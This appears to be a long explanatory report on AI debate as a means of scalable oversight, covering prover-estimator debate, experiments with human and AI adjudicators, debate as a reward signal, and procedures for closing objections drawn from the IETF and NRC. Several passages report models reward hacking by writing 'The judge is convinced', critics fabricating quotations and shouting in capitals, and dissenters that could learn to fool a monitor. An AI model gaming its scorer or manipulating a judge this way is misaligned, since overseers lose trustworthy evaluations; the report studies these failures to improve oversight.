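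Honest arguments on the same problems were also long. In two partly written examples, each with about 30 steps, the widest disagreement between the two sides on any final step was near certainty versus 96%. The adjudicator often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to rule correctly, which is hard for someone who isn't a physicist.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes the critic's task. The *prover* defends an answer, as the author did above. The critic becomes an *estimator*, who only states how likely each subclaim is to be true and no longer has to find the false one.

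1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true. The prover earns a small reward if a random draw with that probability matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It also splits the claim into a few subclaims that together determine whether the claim is true.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely each combination of true and false answers is.
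4. A random draw from those probabilities gives each subclaim an answer, and these answers imply a result for the claim, 1 for true or 0 for false. If this result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, the prover gains the difference and the estimator loses it. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses that amount.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process returns to step 2 with the estimator's probability for that subclaim.
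6. At the last level, the adjudicator decides the chosen subclaim directly, and this ruling replaces the random draw in step 4.

In the example with N, the estimator can determine that one of the ten ranges contains a factor but not which one. It assigns a probability of 0 to "N is prime" and 90% to each of the ten subclaims, with exactly one of them false. These probabilities are consistent because if all ten subclaims were true, N would be prime, which the estimator has ruled out.

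Suppose, for simplicity, that the adjudicator can check a range directly. The prover picks a range and says the 90% estimate is too low. Nine times in ten the range contains no factor and the prover gains 0.1; one time in ten it does and the prover loses 0.9. The average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and saying "too high" also averages zero. To gain on average, the prover would have to know where the factor is.

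An honest prover needs protection as well, because an estimator could give a true claim a low probability. If the prover knows all the right answers, it can keep picking the subclaim on which the estimator is furthest from the truth. Eventually either the estimator or the adjudicator's ruling contradicts the estimator's earlier probabilities. The stakes rise each round so that the prover's gain from this contradiction outweighs any earlier losses.

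This protection fails if the estimator can spread a large error across many subclaims. Suppose a claim depends on 100 subclaims, all true. The estimator says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so it gives each a 99% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks, that estimate is off by just one percentage point. Yet if exactly one subclaim is false, as the estimator says, the main claim is certainly false.

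The guarantee for an honest prover therefore needs a condition called *stability*. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The split is ρ-stable if the result for the main claim is then wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are related. In the example with 100 subclaims, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error on each can make the result for the main claim wrong every time.

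A claim supported by many separate pieces of evidence is more stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. If 60 of 90 studies are favourable, at least 15 of those 60 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If each is wrong with probability ε, the expected number of wrong ones is 60ε. The probability that 15 or more are wrong can't exceed 60ε / 15, or 4ε, since otherwise the expected number would exceed 60ε, so ρ is 4.

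With d levels below the first, an honest prover who knows the answers and has a ρ-stable split can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). For d = 3, that is 1/256 when ρ is 4 but 1/100,000,000 when ρ is 100. A long mathematical proof in which every step has to hold is therefore a poor fit, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving such parts to a formal proof checker. An unstable split may lead the protocol to reject a true claim, but it doesn't help a dishonest prover, because the estimator's side of the guarantee doesn't require stability.

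The guarantee concerns average rewards over many questions, so it gives reason to expect training to favour correct answers but doesn't show who is right in a particular dispute. The bound on the estimator's work grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim, so even ten subclaims would be too many in practice. An earlier preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which left an error in the main proof. The July 2026 version fixes this by using the separate probability of each subclaim.

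There is little practical evidence yet. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the two roles on long reasoning tasks. They report misaligned incentives even though they designed the rewards to match the theory.

### People and AI models as adjudicators

Most experiments use simpler debates, in which each side gives arguments and the adjudicator picks a winner. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgments from people and more than 75,000 from AI models. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. The adjudicators chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

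About half of the people started with a false general belief about the topic. The AI models in this table were assigned no beliefs.

| Adjudicator | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
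| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gains for people and GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. In a comparison condition, people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the two statements, and their accuracy went from 51% to 49%. Having an opposing side therefore seems to matter, and people did not improve just by spending longer on the question.

People and models most likely differed because debate helps when it supplies information the adjudicator lacks. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had little to learn and could be persuaded to abandon correct answers. Gemma had more to learn, but it may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments. People still ended up right less often than most of the models, so this experiment doesn't show that a person who has read a debate is a better adjudicator than a strong model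 that hasn't.

People were more often right when they were more confident after the debate. Across the single-adjudicator and group experiments, their accuracy was 61% overall and 75% when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, which they did in only 28% of judgments. An organiser could accept confident rulings and send the rest to someone with more expertise.

### Panels of adjudicators

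Carro and colleagues also tested groups. When people read the debate and then voted separately, with votes weighted by confidence, the group decision was right 65.3% of the time, compared with 45.8% before the debate. Discussion after the debate did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63% before they talked and 62% afterwards.

The AI panels had three or seven models each. The researchers instructed some models to start from a true general belief and the others from a false one, with one side in the majority by one. Some panels were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and others mixed models from several companies. The table shows how often judges in the minority changed their answers during discussion.

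| Panel | Minority judges who gave up a right answer | Minority judges who gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, the judges who were right gave way more often than those who were wrong, even though they had been more confident. In the mixed panels, the judges who were wrong gave way more often. This difference is statistically clear for seven judges but could be chance for three. In the martingale model of discussion, a lone objector also gives way whether or not it is right, but the model, unlike the uniform panels, has no tendency towards the wrong answer.

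Requiring the uniform panels to agree on an answer reduced their accuracy further. When the majority started out right, the requirement lowered the share of correct decisions from 93% to 82%. Seven-judge mixed panels, which did not have to agree, improved from 58% to 64% during discussion.

These results support mixing models on a panel that deliberates, but they don't show why it works. The judges on the mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so the benefit may not come from the models. The judges held their beliefs because they were instructed to, and some may have refused to change their minds for the same reason. Carro and colleagues did not test mixed panels that vote without deliberating, which might do as well with less compute. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not reliably improve its accuracy under any of the rules.

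### Debate as a training signal

AI developers often train a model by having another model score its answers, then making high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The trained model may learn to get high scores without doing the task well, which is called *reward hacking*. Debate might prevent this by showing the scorer a critic's objections. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training the debaters raised the adjudicator's accuracy by about four percentage points on a reading task. Two studies from 2026 examine whether debate improves the scores themselves.

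Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each answer was right, and the share of favourable votes was the reward for the answer's author. In the debate condition, the same trained model also played a critic, rewarded with the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

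Without a critic, the author's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. It learned to add remarks that impersonated the adjudicator or the critic, such as "The judge is convinced", and about 90% of its answers contained them by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability is more useful than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

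*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured, without any training, how accurately a weaker model labels a stronger model's answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles as right or wrong. In the comparison condition, the stronger model defended its answer alone. In debate, a critic could agree or disagree with the answer. The measure was macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for right and wrong answers so that an adjudicator can't do well by approving everything.

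Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models and made no measurable difference for the other two. Where it helped, the adjudicator approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the adjudicator at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the adjudicator treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. In the other two, the critic was no better than the adjudicator. The critic also made the adjudicator much less likely to check the answer itself, and the adjudicator often just summarised what the critic had said.

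Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), by the same researchers, adds mathematics problems and concludes that the adjudicator also needs a minimum level of ability. Gemma's poor results in the experiment by Carro and colleagues fit that conclusion.

### How debaters exploit the adjudicator

Debaters are rewarded for persuading the adjudicator, whether or not they are right. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critics wrote longer and longer objections, and because the adjudicator favoured long answers, they soon won almost every debate. The researchers then limited objections to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised critics for going over. All three limits kept training stable, though at 150 words the critics became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. However, a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

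Telling critics to be honest had no lasting effect. Some were told to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws, while others were told to present the strongest case against every solution. By the end of training, both groups rarely conceded anything and quibbled about the wording of problems, because their rewards depended only on winning.

Critics behaved worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the adjudicator by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The critics invented quotations from the author's solution and put their accusations in capital letters. Giving the author a rebuttal brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger adjudicator, although the rebuttals were also full of capital letters. An organiser can stop invented quotations more easily by automatically searching the work for every passage that a critic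 quotes.

Some other restrictions failed. Asking the adjudicator to choose the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking than asking it to score one at a time. Allowing draws or using a critic that didn't learn along with the author gave no improvement over having no critic.

Persuasive tricks also work on people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one AI-written debate about a detective story and decided who was guilty. The researchers had rewritten one side of most debates to repeat an early impression, include logical fallacies, use technical jargon or run longer. These changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The four techniques had similar effects, but no single technique's effect was statistically significant.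 Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI model, so these techniques probably have less effect on average.

That effect is small compared with the 16 points people gained from debate in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. The debaters in both studies had no training against their human judges. A model that had thousands of attempts to persuade the same adjudicator would probably find better tricks, as Kenton's critics did.

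### When debate is worth its cost

If someone can check an objection directly, debate only adds work and a chance of being misled. Checking the sign error in the opening example takes three numbers and some subtraction, and a disputed line of code may need only a test.

A single capable adjudicator is also enough when the critics have no more knowledge than it does. Laddha and colleagues had groups of small models debate whether answers were right, and no group scored higher than its strongest member did alone. The best group scored 87.0%, while one good model working alone scored 89.6% at about a third of the cost.

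Debate is a better choice when the critics can find faults that the adjudicator would miss but could confirm once someone pointed them out. An organiser can test for this on a sample of work with known faults by comparing the critics' accuracy with the adjudicator's and seeing whether the adjudicator checks the critics' claims. If the adjudicator mostly repeats the critics, the organiser can require it to cite a calculation or a passage from the work for each ruling.

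A sensible starting point is one objection with no replies. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave almost all of the benefit and that further exchanges made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped their weakened adjudicator but not their standard one. A rebuttal is therefore worth adding mainly when the adjudicator can't work through the problem by itself.

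Debate is least trustworthy for a long argument in which one wrong step invalidates the whole argument and the critic can't find it. If the critic has separate evidence that the conclusion is false, as with the test on N, the adjudicator should examine that evidence directly. If the adjudicator can't evaluate the evidence either, the objection is unresolved, even if the author won every exchange.

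## Rules for closing an objection

After the argument, someone has to record the objection as upheld, refuted or unresolved. Even a good review can fail at this step if the manager who wrote the disputed passage also rules on it, or if a critic stops replying without conceding and the organiser takes the silence for agreement.

### Who has to prove what

The critic first needs to name a claim, give a reason for doubting it and tell the adjudicator where to look. The burden of proof then passes to whoever defends the work, because they are asking everyone else to rely on it.

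The objection determines what the author has to prove. If a critic says that a proof gives no argument for its third lemma, and the author can't supply one, the adjudicator should uphold the objection even though the lemma may be true. If the critic says that the lemma is false but has no counterexample, and the author still has no proof, the objection is unresolved because nobody has shown whether the lemma is false. Recording the two objections separately lets the author fill the gap later and avoids a false claim that the lemma was refuted.

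Before closing an objection, an adjudicator can check that five things have happened:

1. The critic has confirmed that the written summary of the objection is correct.
2. Somebody has answered that objection, with evidence, and not a similar one that is easier to answer.
3. Somebody with no stake in the result has checked the answer.
4. The record gives the decision, the reasons and what would reopen the question.
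5. The critic has had a chance to point out a mistake in the reasons.

Two organisations have used versions of these rules for decades. One writes internet standards and the other regulates nuclear power.

### Rough consensus at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has no formal members and therefore no defined set of voters. Its working groups look for "rough consensus" instead of voting. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014, RFC 7282) explains what rough consensus means.

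The chair of a working group can declare rough consensus without full agreement once the group has properly considered every technical objection and has either changed the design or given reasons for leaving it alone. In Resnick's terms, the group must address every issue but need not accommodate it. For example, an engineer may object that protocol X is more complicated than protocol Y. The others agree that it is, but they already have working code similar to X and think an untested design is riskier. Because the group has answered the objection, the chair can go ahead even though the engineer still disagrees.

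A design choice may be worth keeping despite a real shortcoming if its other advantages outweigh it. But a proof fails if a necessary step is false, whatever its other advantages, so the only way to address that objection is to repair the step or withdraw the result.

Resnick's best-known example has a hundred people in favour of a protocol and five against. The five object that it will congest the network because it cannot slow down when traffic builds up. Nobody answers the objection, and the hundred write only that the document is ready. There is no rough consensus, because none of their messages deals with congestion. If somebody had shown that the protocol does slow down, the chair could have gone ahead over the objections of all five.

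The objectors can also be in the majority. For example, a handful of experts explain to a colleague why they prefer a well-tested algorithm to the colleague's more elegant one. The colleague then recruits a hundred people, mostly from the same company, to post messages of support. The chair asks each of them for information the group hasn't considered, and nobody replies. The chair can still declare rough consensus, though Resnick admits that this is probably the hardest decision a chair could face. The rule is even more useful with AI critics, because an organiser can make a hundred copies of one model in seconds.

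The group still has to answer an objection even if the critic who raised it gives up or disappears. Resnick warns chairs not to count "Forget it, do what you want" as agreement. The same goes for two critics who each drop a sound objection in return for the other's silence, since both problems remain unanswered.

The wording of the question also affects the answers a chair gets. "Is everyone OK with choice A?" invites people to say that they would have preferred something else. Resnick suggests asking whether anyone can't live with choice A, and why. Groups at the IETF sometimes hum for or against a proposal, but Resnick recommends this mainly for deciding where to start the discussion. A poll near the end can discourage a minority from speaking.

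These rules rely on a chair who understands the objection. A chair who doesn't may wrongly decide that the group has answered it. Participants can therefore appeal, and a technical error is always a valid reason to do so. Resnick supports these principles with invented examples rather than data, and says that many of the IETF's decisions had become hard to distinguish from votes. The document is a good source of rules but gives no evidence of how often they lead to the right decision.

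### Written dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two formal procedures for staff who disagree with the agency. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, explains that a *non-concurrence* concerns a draft document, while a *differing professional opinion* concerns a position the agency has already adopted. The NRC (2023) set out the rules for differing opinions in a directive:

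1. The employee writes down the agency's position, what is wrong with it, what could happen if it stays in place, and some alternatives. The employee can also nominate people to review the matter.
2. A programme manager screens the submission and may try to resolve it informally.
3. A panel, normally of three people, takes the case. If the employee nominated anyone, one member should come from that list. No member should have authority over the employee or, as far as possible, have helped to form the disputed position.
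4. The panel writes a short summary of the issues and asks the employee to correct it. It then reviews those issues, leaving aside the employee's qualifications and motives.
5. The panel reports to a senior manager, who makes the decision and gives written reasons that an independent reader can follow. The panel's advice is not binding.
6. The employee has 15 business days to appeal. The agency's top official or the Commission itself then makes a final decision.

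The summary in step 4 is easy to copy and keeps a panel from answering a question nobody asked, which is a common failure. Step 5 is weaker because the manager who decides normally runs the office that produced the disputed document.

Filing a dissent does not stop the agency's work. The employee must still carry out tasks that follow from the final decision. If the issue seems to pose an immediate danger to the public, senior officials can act on it without waiting for the panel. The employee can withdraw the dissent, but the manager may continue to pursue the issue, and the agency keeps the file.

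| | IETF | NRC, under the 2023 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the objection | The working group | An independent panel |
| Who decides | The group's chair | A senior manager, usually from the office in dispute |
| What the objector receives | A reasoned explanation | The panel's report and a written decision |
| What reopens an answered objection | A point the group has not answered | Significant new information |
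| Who can appeal | Any participant | Employees, but not contractors |

### Delay and distrust

A procedure that is sound on paper can work badly in practice. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000) included interviews with 27 people who had filed dissents. At that time, employees first filed an informal "view" and could turn it into a formal "opinion" if unhappy with the answer. Only 9 of the 27 believed that the agency had directly addressed their issues. Of the 21 who commented on whether the process was effective, 11 thought it wasn't. Even so, 18 said they would use it again.

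Delays were common. The guidelines allowed 49 days for a view, but only one of the seven offices the auditors examined met its deadlines, and the offices' averages ranged from 45 to 198 days. Formal opinions took about 200 days on average, or more than 900 when the average included one that had taken five years and another that was still open after six. One director waited seven months after receiving a panel's recommendations to tell the employee the decision.

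Sixteen of the 27 filers said that some form of retaliation follows a dissent. Across all 59 interviews, 18 people described 30 instances of what they saw as retaliation or discouragement. The auditors recorded these perceptions without establishing what the managers had intended. Some of the 30 were complaints about the process itself, such as a late decision. But the perception alone does harm by discouraging people from filing objections, which then can't be settled. One long-serving employee had advised a newer colleague not to file because it would damage the colleague's career.

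The audit also describes two cases that raise doubts about a panel's independence. In one, every panel member reported to a director who disagreed with the employee, and the panel rejected the dissent. A later panel, whose members did not report to that director, reversed the decision. In the other, the employee who filed the dissent said that the panel member assigned to check some calculations had originally done them. Two cases are too few to show how common such conflicts are, but an organiser can avoid both by checking who wrote the disputed passage before choosing an adjudicator.

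Closing an objection also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. One panel rejected an employee's technical point but found other flaws and recommended improvements. The office director agreed to them, but the division director who had to make the changes ignored them. An upheld objection therefore needs a named person to make the repair and a date for it, and somebody should check the repair before marking the case finished.

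Eighteen years later, Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about the NRC's two procedures. People who filed dissents worried mostly about whether the process was effective, while the managers who decided them worried mostly about how much staff time it took. Harrison says the project's biggest challenge was to improve the reviews while using fewer staff hours.

### Removing the right to appeal

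The NRC's *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs* (2025), a report to Congress, describes a new process that limits a non-concurrence to 20 days, compared with a previous average of 59 business days, and a differing opinion to 30 days, compared with an earlier goal of 135 business days. It allows no appeals. The NRC points out that since 2008 staff had filed 63 differing opinions and appealed 25 of the decisions, and only one appeal had changed the outcome.

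The agency concludes that appeals aren't worth the resources they take, but these numbers don't establish that. If every appeal takes the same resources, the process is worthwhile when the one changed outcome is worth more than the resources spent on all 25 appeals. At a nuclear regulator, a single corrected safety decision could easily be worth that much. The low rate of reversals might mean that the original decisions were nearly always right, or that senior officials tended to support their managers. To find out, somebody from outside the agency would have to re-examine some of the 24 unsuccessful appeals. The possibility of an appeal may also make managers more careful in their original decisions, and that benefit wouldn't show up in the count of reversals.

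In 2018, by contrast, the people Harrison interviewed had largely agreed that the NRC would keep both procedures even if neither ever changed a decision, because the agency valued giving staff a formal way to express dissent and get an answer.

The new process also rates each issue's significance as low, medium or high. Staff document low-rated issues and close them without further action, review medium ones, and move high ones to other procedures. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) similarly recommends matching effort to safety significance and finding ways to resolve disputes without escalating them. This is sensible as long as the ratings are right. But an objection may get a low rating because the rater didn't understand it, so low-rated objections should stay on the record as unexamined.

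Written dissents can remain useful to people outside the organisation. In September 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter asking the NRC's chairman for non-concurrences that staff had filed, as part of an inquiry into the agency's extensive rule changes.

### Keeping track of replies to replies

After a few rounds of objections and replies, it can be hard to tell which arguments still hold. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a simple way to work this out. Dung's *argumentation framework* consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which others. It ignores what the arguments are about and how many people support them.

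The most cautious way to decide which arguments survive gives the *grounded* outcome:

1. Accept every argument that has no attackers, or whose attackers have all been rejected.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Repeat both steps until nothing changes. Any argument left over is undecided.

The drug trial from earlier gives an example. With 18 known relapses in the drug group, the claim that the drug halves relapses holds only if no more than two of the ten patients who left early also relapsed. Start with three arguments:

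- A: The drug halves the relapse rate.
- B: The calculation leaves out the ten patients who left early. (B attacks A.)
- C: Hospital records show that only one of the ten relapsed. (C attacks B.)

Nothing attacks C, so the review accepts it. C attacks B, so the review rejects B. B was A's only attacker, so the review accepts A and treats the objection as refuted.

Now suppose a critic notices something about the records:

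- D: The hospital sent the records of the wrong ten patients. (D attacks C.)

Nothing attacks D, so D is accepted and C is rejected. That leaves B with no attackers, so B is accepted and A is rejected. The objection is upheld because the claim lacks support as it stands.

Finally, replace D with a different fourth argument:

- D: The insurer's records show that six of the ten relapsed. (D attacks C, and C attacks D. D also attacks A, since 24 relapses are too many.)

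Every argument now has an attacker, so the procedure accepts nothing in the first step and stops. All four arguments are undecided, and the objection stays unresolved until somebody finds out which records are right.

F(S) is the set of arguments for which every attacker is attacked by at least one member of S. The grounded set is the result of applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set. With the wrong patients' records, F(∅) = {D}, F({D}) = {B, D}, and F({B, D}) = {B, D}, so B and D are the accepted arguments. There is always exactly one grounded set, and a computer can find it quickly even for thousands of arguments.

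The framework is useful for minority objections because one accepted argument that defeats a claim itself is enough to reject the claim, even if a hundred arguments support it. It also puts the burden of proof on the defender, because an objection with no reply is automatically accepted.

The framework doesn't determine whether each attack is sound. Suppose D had been "The hospital's records are handwritten". That is no reason to doubt them, but if the adjudicator enters it as an attack on C, the procedure rejects C and upholds the objection. In a simple chain like this one, each new reply at the end reverses the result, so whoever replies last wins. The adjudicator therefore has to check that every attack is sound before adding it. The framework also treats an attack as either present or absent, so it can't represent a reply that only makes an argument somewhat less likely.

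### When to overturn a majority

Sometimes an adjudicator can't check the disputed point and has only evidence about which side is more likely to be right. Whether to overturn the majority then depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

Let p be the probability that the minority is right. Compared with leaving the majority's decision in place, a right overturn gains b and a wrong one costs c. The expected gain from overturning is pb − (1 − p)c, which is positive when

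p > c / (b + c)

If wrongly overturning the majority does as much harm as rightly overturning it does good, an overturn is justified only when the minority is more likely right than wrong. If it does four times as much harm, the probability that the minority is right has to exceed 4/5.

The starting point for p is how often minorities are right in similar disputes. In the three-model debates that He and colleagues ran, the lone dissenter was right in 175 of 686 split votes, so the odds against the dissenter were 511 to 175, or 2.92 to 1. If wrongly siding with the minority is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, an adjudicator needs evidence about 2.9 times likelier to appear if the minority is right than if it is wrong. If wrongly siding with the minority is four times as bad, the evidence has to be 4 × 2.92, or about 11.7, times likelier.

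Suppose a checking tool reports a problem with the majority's reasoning in 60% of the cases where the minority is right and 10% of the cases where the minority is wrong. A warning is then six times as likely if the minority is right, so it raises the probability that the minority is right from 25.5% to 67%. That is enough to overturn the majority if wrongly overturning it is as bad as wrongly upholding it, but not if wrongly overturning it is four times as bad. A counterexample that anyone can reproduce is much stronger evidence, since it should almost never appear if the claim is true.

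The relative harm of the two errors can also favour the minority. If missing a fault is four times as bad as making an unnecessary correction, then b is 4c and the threshold is only 20%. The base rate of 25.5% is above that, so siding with every dissenter would be better than following every majority.

How often the dissenter is right varies a lot with the kind of question. The dissenter was right in 47% of splits on common-sense questions but in only 14% of splits about what a pronoun refers to. If wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting an objection are equally bad, accepting one requires evidence that is at least 1.1 times as likely if the dissenter is right as if the dissenter is wrong for common-sense questions, and 6.1 times as likely for pronouns. An organiser should therefore estimate the rate from past disputes of the same kind.

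### Minority Sentinel

He and colleagues built a system called Minority Sentinel to make this decision automatically. It uses a statistical model made of many small decision trees, with 22 features of a debate as input. Ten describe how the models argued, such as whether the dissenter kept its position and how often others endorsed its reasoning. Four describe the pattern of votes, and eight are GPT-4o's ratings of the quality of the arguments, made without access to the right answer. The system estimates the probability that the minority is right and overturns the majority if that probability is above a threshold.

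This table compares it with three alternatives. The last two columns give the net result for all 686 splits, counting each correct overturn as 1.

| Method | Right overturns | Wrong overturns | Net, equal costs | Net, fourfold cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −336 | −1,869 |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −24 | −306 |
| Simpler statistical model, same features | 24 | 12 | +12 | −24 |
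| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +30 | +3 |

The AI judge had some ability to recognise a correct minority. It overturned 40% of wrong majorities and 18% of correct ones, so it was 2.2 times as likely to overturn when the minority was right. But this ratio had to exceed 2.9, because correct majorities were that much more common than correct minorities, so following the judge did more harm than good. Minority Sentinel's ratio was about 12.7, which is just high enough even if a wrong overturn counts four times as much as a correct one. It achieved this by overturning rarely, which left 136 of the 175 correct minorities outvoted.

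These results are probably too favourable because of how He and colleagues chose the thresholds. They trained the model on some questions and tested it on others. But for each of the six question sets, they then tried 91 thresholds on the test predictions. Among the thresholds that preserved at least 95% of the correct majorities, they kept the one with the largest net gain, and they reported its gain on those same predictions. A very high threshold overturns almost nothing, so its net gain is about zero. The best of 91 thresholds would therefore rarely show a loss, even if the predictions were worthless. This makes the gains on all six question sets, and in all 20 repeats with different random seeds, weaker evidence than they seem.

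When He and colleagues used one threshold for all the questions, the gain in overall accuracy fell from 1.71 percentage points to 1.08. They had chosen that threshold on the same data too, so the gain on new questions could be smaller still. Some of the gain is probably real, because fixed thresholds from 0.61 to 0.95 all improved accuracy. They acknowledge the risk of overfitting, especially since one question set had only 33 splits.

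A deeper problem with using such a system to close objections is that it mostly judges how critics behave, whereas AgentAuditor compares their reasons at the step where they disagree. In six of the nine wrong overturns, the mistaken dissenter behaved like a correct one, for example by holding firm and offering arguments that seemed new. A critic trained to win could learn to do this deliberately, much as trained debaters learned to exploit their adjudicators. It seems safer to use the system's probability to decide which disputes to examine first.

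### When to ask an expert

An adjudicator can also pass the dispute to somebody who knows more. Suppose an expert always gives the right answer and costs h to consult. Compared with keeping the majority's decision, consulting the expert has an expected gain of pb − h. That is better than keeping the decision if p is above h / b, and better than overturning it immediately if p is below 1 − h / c. The adjudicator should therefore ask the expert when

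h / b < p < 1 − h / c

If a right overturn gains 10, a wrong one loses 10 and the expert costs 1, consulting the expert is the best choice when the chance that an overturn would be right is between 10% and 90%. An adjudicator who knew only the base rate of 25.5% would therefore send all 686 splits to the expert. The 175 corrections would gain 1,750 and the consultations would cost 686, for a net gain of 1,064. Minority Sentinel's 30 net corrections would gain 300. If the expert cost 3, the range would shrink to between 30% and 70%, and consulting on every split would produce a net loss. A score that identifies the more doubtful cases would then be valuable.

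Real experts make mistakes, which narrows the range further, and one who shares the panel's blind spot may add nothing.

A person should make some decisions whatever the probability is. A model may be able to settle a factual question, such as whether a safety test contains an error. But someone who will answer for the consequences should decide whether a known risk is acceptable, because that is not a factual question.

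### Repeated objections and stopping

If every open objection blocks a decision, one person can stop the work indefinitely by repeating "No!", which is why, according to Resnick, the IETF doesn't require full consensus. When the same objection keeps coming back, the chair can restate it, summarise the answer, and declare rough consensus unless somebody raises a different objection. This gives the critic a chance to correct any misunderstanding by the chair.

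The NRC's 2023 directive bars an issue that the agency has already considered, unless there is significant new information. Harrison had proposed a less strict rule. A manager could decide a repeated issue without a panel if there was nothing new and the earlier review had been thorough and reached the right conclusion, and the employee could still appeal.

A critic should be able to reopen a closed objection by pointing to a specific error in the recorded reasons, even without new information. If new information were always required, a bad decision could stand even when the critic can show that the adjudicator made an arithmetic mistake. Repeating the original argument in different words should not be enough.

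An AI critic can also block a decision by endlessly raising new objections. Limiting how many it may file would risk losing a good one. Harrison reports that senior managers at the NRC wanted to keep entry to the process open and vary the effort spent on each case. A review can likewise accept every objection but let only some delay the decision, such as those that would undermine the main result if they were right.

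The exchange over an objection can end when a check settles it, when a full round adds no new evidence, or when time runs out. In the last two cases, the adjudicator rules on the evidence already on record. If that evidence isn't enough, the adjudicator marks the objection as unresolved, since a missed deadline doesn't refute either side.

Work may have to go ahead before an objection is resolved. At the time of Harrison's report, an NRC manager with a compelling reason could sign a document before the agency had finished evaluating a non-concurrence. Harrison recommended that the manager first coordinate with the office that runs the non-concurrence process. In a smaller review, it may be enough for a named person to accept the risk in writing and set a date to revisit it.

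Suppose the authors of the drug trial manage to trace six of the ten missing patients, and one of the six relapsed. The known total is now 19 relapses, and the other four patients could raise it to 23, compared with 40 in the placebo group. The entry for the objection might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The drug halves the relapse rate |
| Objection | The calculation leaves out ten patients who left early |
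| Answer | The authors traced six of them, and one had relapsed |
| Decision | Unresolved: the claim holds only if at most one of the other four relapsed |
| Decided by | A statistician who did not work on the trial |
| Reopen when | The hospital finds records for the other four |
| Until then | The paper says that the drug cuts relapses by at least 40% |

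## When to hand a dispute to a formal proof checker

Under the rules so far, somebody has to judge whether a reply answers an objection, and that judge can be wrong. If the dispute is whether a conclusion follows from its premises, a program called a *proof checker* can sometimes decide it instead.

Someone first writes the claim in a formal language, in which every symbol has an exact definition. A person or an AI model then writes a proof in which every step must follow one of a fixed set of rules. A small program inside the checker, the *kernel*, accepts the proof only if every step is allowed. In HOL Light, one such checker, the kernel has ten rules and three axioms and is a few hundred lines of code.

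Lean is the checker most popular among mathematicians. The sign error from the opening example looks like this in Lean:

```
import Mathlib

theorem right_sign (a b c : ℤ) : a - (b - c) = a - b + c := by
  ring

theorem wrong_sign : ¬ ∀ a b c : ℤ, a - (b - c) = a - b - c := by
  intro h
  have h2 := h 5 3 1
  norm_num at h2
```

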